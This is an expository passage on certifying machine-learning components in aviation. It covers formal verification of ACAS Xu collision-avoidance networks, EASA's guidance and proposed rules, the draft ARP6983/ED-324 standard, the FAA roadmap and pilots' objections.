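### What formal verification has shown

Formal verification can prove a statement for every input in a given range, whereas simulations test only a sample of encounters. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about whether 45 ACAS Xu networks follow the ten rules. Three tools answered all of them within the limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the rule holds in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and others remained unanswered.

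These rules concern one advisory at a time, so a network could satisfy all of them and its advisories could still lead to a collision. To rule out collisions, researchers also have to model how the aircraft responds and what the network advises next. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HCAS and VCAS and proved that the networks avoid near mid-air collisions if the aircraft's manoeuvres stay within certain limits. Their HCAS proof assumed one fixed speed for each aircraft.

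Bak and Tran tried to prove the same for the ACAS Xu networks at all speeds. They worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft out of range, rounding the aircraft's states to a grid to make this feasible. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system, but their search still usually found collisions within a minute. They confirmed these collisions using the original networks without rounding. Random simulation finds such cases much more slowly. It found about 17 collisions in 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 20 million when the vertical separation was changing.

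The rounded system was provably safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That range starts at about 592 knots, and the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, so the proof applies to almost none of the speeds at which the system would operate. Bak and Tran found another collision at 964 feet per second.

They analysed the networks but not the tables, so it is unclear how many of these collisions a Safety Net would prevent. One collision followed a sudden change of advisory when the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this jump causes many of HCAS's errors, so the network may well have caused this collision. In another, the intruder was fast and the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way once the intruder came within the system's range of 60,760 feet. Storing the network's exceptions would probably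 not help there, since the system would still start too late.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule. An assessor could use these bounds in a fault tree more easily than a proof that the network breaks the rule somewhere, because such a proof does not show how often the failure would occur. However, the bounds depend on the assumed probability of each input.

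### Why the method does not work for camera images

Developers can list all of a network's mistakes only if it has few enough possible inputs to test every one. Even the 128 brightness values in the GE runway study would allow 10¹²⁸ combinations if each were rounded to ten levels. Coarser rounding would reduce that number, but it would make different scenes look the same, and a distant glider that covers only a few pixels could disappear.

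The ACAS X table is the network's specification, so a program can check the network against it without human help. No such table exists for images, so a person or another instrument has to establish where the runway is in a photograph or whether there is an aircraft in the sky.

Formal verification of image networks is also less advanced. The best tool in the 2026 competition answered 80% of one set of questions about networks that classify small photographs. These questions cover only whether slight changes to the pixels can change the network's answer, so a network that consistently misclassifies an object could pass.

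Developers can still use exhaustive checking for learned models that come after the camera network. A taxiing controller, for example, receives only estimates of position and heading. If a learned model replaced it, developers could round both inputs to a grid and check every combination. This would show that the aircraft steers correctly for each estimate, but not that the estimates are right.

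## What European and American guidance requires

As of the end of 2026, aviation has no binding rules written for learned models. EASA has issued guidance and proposed rules, SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint industry standard, and the FAA has published a plan.

| Text | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for AI that assists people or works alongside them | Final since March 2024, not binding |
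| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in all of aviation | Published in November 2025, comments closed |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | Extends the guidance to autonomous systems and more kinds of AI | Published in June 2026, comments closed in August |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint standard for developing aviation systems with machine learning | Draft |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan for future policy | Published in 2024, not binding |

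EASA can apply its concept papers to individual projects through certification review items, which it also used for PilotEye. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before changing its rules. EASA wrote this one in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems it must build into aviation law. Comments were originally due by 10 February 2026, and the consultation was over by the end of March. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

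The NPA covers aviation in general terms. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect it to the existing rules for areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities but did not include the second proposal.

The joint standard is also late. A presentation for an August 2025 FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation in August 2025, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in autumn 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

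### Whether a wrong output counts as a failure

In Issue 2, EASA keeps the established assessment process and adds steps for learned models. Applicants must list the ML component's failure modes and how each one is detected, and in a quantitative assessment they must also conservatively estimate each one's probability. When a working network misses a sign, the miss therefore counts as an occurrence of a failure mode and goes into the fault tree alongside the camera failure.

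EASA uses the word "error" mainly for mistakes in the development process. Its version of development assurance for trained models is called learning assurance, which it defines as finding and correcting errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". Developers therefore have to correct a batch of wrongly labelled images, but they may accept some missed signs if the share of misses stays within the specified level.

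EASA also asks applicants to sort their sources of uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set has few images taken in low sun, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and some of it always remains. Applicants are to deal with epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance and allow for aleatory uncertainty in their calculations.

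Despite this division, the calculated probability has to include misses in low sun, which may come from missing training examples, as well as misses from sensor noise, because both happen in service. A measured miss rate includes both if enough of the test images were taken in low sun.

In 2023, members of the committee behind the joint standard disagreed about whether models have failure rates. The committee has since moved towards treating models as software. Under its 2025 draft, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and only the supporting hardware fails at random. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under this approach, a network that misses 10% of signs is correct if its requirement allows it to miss 10%.

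The two approaches can give different results for the same aircraft. The runway sign alert has a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If 1% of encounters have a 90% miss rate, the network still meets its 10% threshold on single images, so it would count as correct software. But the alert fails in about 1% of encounters, and with two signs in a four-hour flight that is 5 × 10⁻³ per flight hour, five times the limit. A fault tree containing only hardware would not show this. EASA's approach would, provided that the applicant estimated the probability for the whole component. An applicant using the standard could avoid the problem by setting the threshold for the confirmed sign instead of the single image, so the safety of the result depends on who chooses the threshold and how.

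### From a safety objective to a model requirement

Pai criticises Issue 2 for not showing how a valid requirement on a model follows from a safety objective. EASA's objective DA-02 does require applicants to record the safety requirements allocated from the system to the ML component, such as performance, reliability and resilience. The safety assessment section, under objective SA-01, includes a nine-step example of how to establish these requirements.

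1. Describe the model's inputs and outputs and the conventional processing around it.
2. List the failure modes of the component.
3. Choose metrics and make an early estimate of the thresholds needed to meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
5. Estimate how much worse the model could do on new inputs, and add a margin to the metrics.
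6. Translate the metrics into probabilities again, now with the margin.
7. Work out how the post-processing changes these probabilities.
8. Look for conditions in which the model does badly, and deal with them, for instance by changing the architecture or limiting the use.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

Steps 4 to 7 work upwards from the model's test score to the behaviour of the component. Only step 3 works down from the safety objective, and EASA gives no method for it. An applicant can still reach a requirement by trial and error. For the sign detector, suppose the first guess is a measured miss rate of 15%. Adding a margin of 1.2 percentage points makes it 16.2%, and Pai's binomial formula then gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³ that the alert fails at a sign, more than five times the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A second guess of 11% becomes 12.2% with the margin and gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which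 meets the target. Pai finds the required miss rate in one calculation by solving the formula for it.

Both ways need a formula for step 7, and Issue 2 gives little guidance on it. EASA says that post-processing usually improves performance, but it warns about correlated errors only for functions duplicated in separate items, not for a single network that processes successive images.

EASA also adds little on whether a requirement is valid. It considers that conventional development methods cover the validation of requirements, and its own advice is mostly to have experts review the operational design domain. Applicants must also report any requirement that arises during training back to the safety assessment, so safety engineers should at least see an unrealistic threshold. Pai's criticism is therefore right about the method. EASA defines the beginning and end of the process and most of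 the steps between, but leaves applicants to find the mathematics.

For step 5, EASA allows either a bound based on the model's complexity or one based on separate evaluation data. Delseny and colleagues found the first intractable in practice. EASA warns that the errors being bounded are averages and that applicants should take this into account. Step 8 addresses this in practice, since it would reveal a detector that performs badly in low sun.

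EASA expected a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to help with these bounds, and has since published the project's final report by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. The project studied how well models generalise, how robust they are, and whether their data are complete and representative. Its results can support steps 4 to 6, but an applicant still has to connect the aircraft's failure condition to the component.

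*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a similar gap, finding "only limited guidance" in EASA's framework on turning assumptions about a system's operation into the evidence needed for learning assurance. The paper is mainly about the operational design domain rather than the probabilities that concern Pai. But a failure probability is valid only for a stated mix of conditions, so an applicant who gets the domain wrong will also get the probability wrong.

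The later texts have not closed the gap so far:

- In proposed Issue 3, EASA presents the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. Developers cannot trace an output to a written rule, so they show that it occurred within the declared conditions. This is useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but a network can also be wrong on a perfectly ordinary image, and the proxy gives no probability for that.
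- The NPA includes a scale of likelihoods, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone regulation website. The scale is per operating hour, and "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. Applicants would still have to convert mistakes per image into failures per hour.
- In the draft joint standard, engineers set performance requirements at system level. That is the right place to start, but it leaves the derivation to them.

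In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants how their evidence is linked to the safety assessment. For now, applicants have to supply the answer.

### Monitoring in flight and records afterwards

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the ML component, which can be narrower. For example, an airline might want to taxi in all daylight conditions, while the developers of its sign detector have tested it only in clear light. In Issue 2, EASA asks for monitoring that detects when an input is outside either domain. Outside the component's domain, something else has to deliver the intended behaviour, perhaps a conventional function that compares the aircraft's position with an airport map. Outside the system's domain, the system can no longer perform its intended function, so EASA expects alerts and procedures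 that keep the aircraft safe.

These requirements are easy to meet for quantities such as altitude. For images, EASA suggests out-of-distribution detectors like those in its work with Daedalean, but these detectors miss some unusual images.

The data that applicants record in service must confirm the assumptions behind the design and reveal trends that reduce safety margins. For aircraft, EASA suggests building on the periodic checks that engineers already derive from a safety analysis, such as those that find hidden failures before they have lasted too long. It also suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service. Manufacturers already have to collect and investigate reports of possible unsafe conditions, which can lead EASA to issue an airworthiness directive, an order to correct the problem.

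Some assumptions are quick to check. Suppose the safety analysis assumed that 1% of sign encounters happen in low sun, and the manufacturer investigates if 5 or more of 100 encounters do. If the assumption is right, the chance of a needless investigation is about 0.3%. If the true share is 10%, the chance of an investigation is about 98%. At two signs per flight, 100 encounters take 50 flights, but these have to be spread over the day and the year because the sun's position changes with both.

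Checking the alert's own failure rate takes far longer because it requires about 15,000 encounters and an independent record of where the signs are. Issue 2 calls for data on accidents and near misses, which would reveal some missed signs, but often after a crew had taxied past them.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says that under the NPA organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain them offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

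### How critical a learned function may be

In Issue 2, EASA initially excludes ML components that contain items at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it accepts only level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet.

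Engineers can normally develop an item to a lower level than its function requires if an independent item backs it up. EASA does not allow this inside an ML component. For example, an applicant whose component needs level C cannot develop the network to level D and rely on level C post-processing to catch the network's mistakes. But one system may contain several ML components with different levels.

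The cap also keeps the numerical objectives closer to what testing can show. By the 3/n rule, it takes 300,000 failure-free hours to show that a large aeroplane meets the limit for a major condition, and 30 million for a hazardous one.

The draft joint standard covers models that learn from labelled data and stop changing before use, in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic management. For aircraft, it has the same ceiling as EASA's Issue 2, so developers cannot use it if the functional hazard assessment leads to a level above C. For air traffic management, its ceiling is higher, because it admits software assurance level 2, which Issue 2 excludes. A developer of an air traffic control tool could therefore follow the standard and still have a system that EASA would not accept under Issue 2. The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, so it does not address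 questions such as how much a traffic detector weakens the pilots' lookout.

If 120magl's summary is accurate, the NPA would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, along with systems that learn in operation. The first exclusion sets a limit by severity rather than by assurance level, and the two do not always correspond.

| Function | Usual level | Issue 2 | NPA, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
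| Hazardous failure, large aeroplane | B | Excluded | Not excluded by severity |
| Major failure, large aeroplane | C | Accepted | Not excluded by severity |
| Catastrophic failure, Class I aeroplane | C | Accepted | Excluded |

The NPA would therefore be looser than Issue 2 for airliners and stricter for the lightest aircraft. It uses hazard classes from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. 120magl gives the example of automated taxiing, with hazard class H3 and level AL3, but does not explain how the assurance levels correspond to levels A to E. EASA has confirmed only that it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first.

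In proposed Issue 3, EASA considers relaxing the assurance level for systems that make flying safer. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a "net safety benefit", which could lower the required level by one step if an EASA board agreed. The reduction could not take the level below a set minimum and would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a system does when it fails, not the accidents it prevents.

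A good traffic detector could make flying safer even if pilots stopped looking out, and a one-step reduction could lower it from level B to C. But if they did stop, an unnoticed failure with a threat present would become catastrophic, and the reduction might not apply. An applicant would therefore have to show that the detector improves safety and that pilots do not come to depend on it entirely.

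Issue 3 also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. These could provide the thousands of sign encounters that a direct test needs. EASA (2026) describes the paper as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with a remote human or none at all. EASA proposes that an independent system could supervise those without a human. That would raise the same difficulty that Cima and colleagues found with monitors for traffic detection, because a supervisor must itself be able to detect an aircraft to recognise that it was missed.

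### The FAA's position

The FAA has no counterpart to EASA's detailed objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned models, which stay fixed after training, from learning models, which change in operation. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses, move to more critical ones as experience grows, and use industry standards where it can. The roadmap gives no method for deriving a model's performance from a safety objective and sets no upper limit like EASA's level C.

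An American applicant therefore works from the general rules. The limits on a failure condition's probability apply whatever its cause, as does the ban on single failures that lead to a catastrophe. The FAA addresses novel features in issue papers for individual projects, as it did for PilotEye. The study it sponsored on the Overarching Properties describes one possible way to argue that a network is acceptable, but it is not policy.

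The FAA's approach gives applicants more freedom than they have in Europe, but less certainty. The FAA has published no limit on the level of a network, so a company could propose one at level A, but it would have to persuade the agency that the network cannot be expected to cause a catastrophe on its own. Once SAE publishes ARP6983, the FAA could accept it as it accepts ARP4754B, which would give American applicants a published method for functions up to level C. The FAA showed interest by hosting the presentation of the draft in August 2025, but that does not commit it to accepting the standard.

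### Objections from pilots

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI may support human decisions but must not have operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. This is an objection to EASA's Level 2, at which a system can select and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it. For example, an alert about a No Entry sign would be Level 1, and automatic braking that the pilot can override would be Level 2.

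EASA says its framework ties the required assurance to how much authority a system has and how badly it could fail. It also says that explanations and human-centred design will help operators understand a system's limits and step in. But it told the Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Pilots may have time to override a wrong braking command on a taxiway, but after touchdown they may have a second or two, so a right to override would help much less.

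The association also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other system, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable. If "the same standards" means the same level of safety, EASA agrees, because Issue 2 requires the risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system. If it means the same methods, no neural network of useful size could pass, since nobody can trace its parameters to written requirements. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the black box, and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. The two sides disagree about whether measured performance can replace an understanding of how the system works, much as Khlaaf disagrees with Durand and colleagues.

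The association also worries that a system may stop giving answers at the edge of its design domain, or make one up without alerting the user. Safety assessment treats the first as a loss of function and the second as a malfunction. EASA's monitoring requirements address both at the edge of the domain. They do less about a wrong answer given with high confidence in the middle of the domain, where the assessment has to rely on the probability estimates.

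The pilots' demands about data could conflict with EASA's monitoring duties. The association wants pilots' operational data to be used only with their collective consent, and never for punishment or commercial gain. But a recording of a sign detector missing a sign may also show the crew taxiing past it. EASA's comments in the article cover the quality and traceability of data, bias and personal information, but not who owns the data or who may use them. Without an agreement on this, pilots would have reason to resist the recordings that manufacturers need to check their failure estimates.
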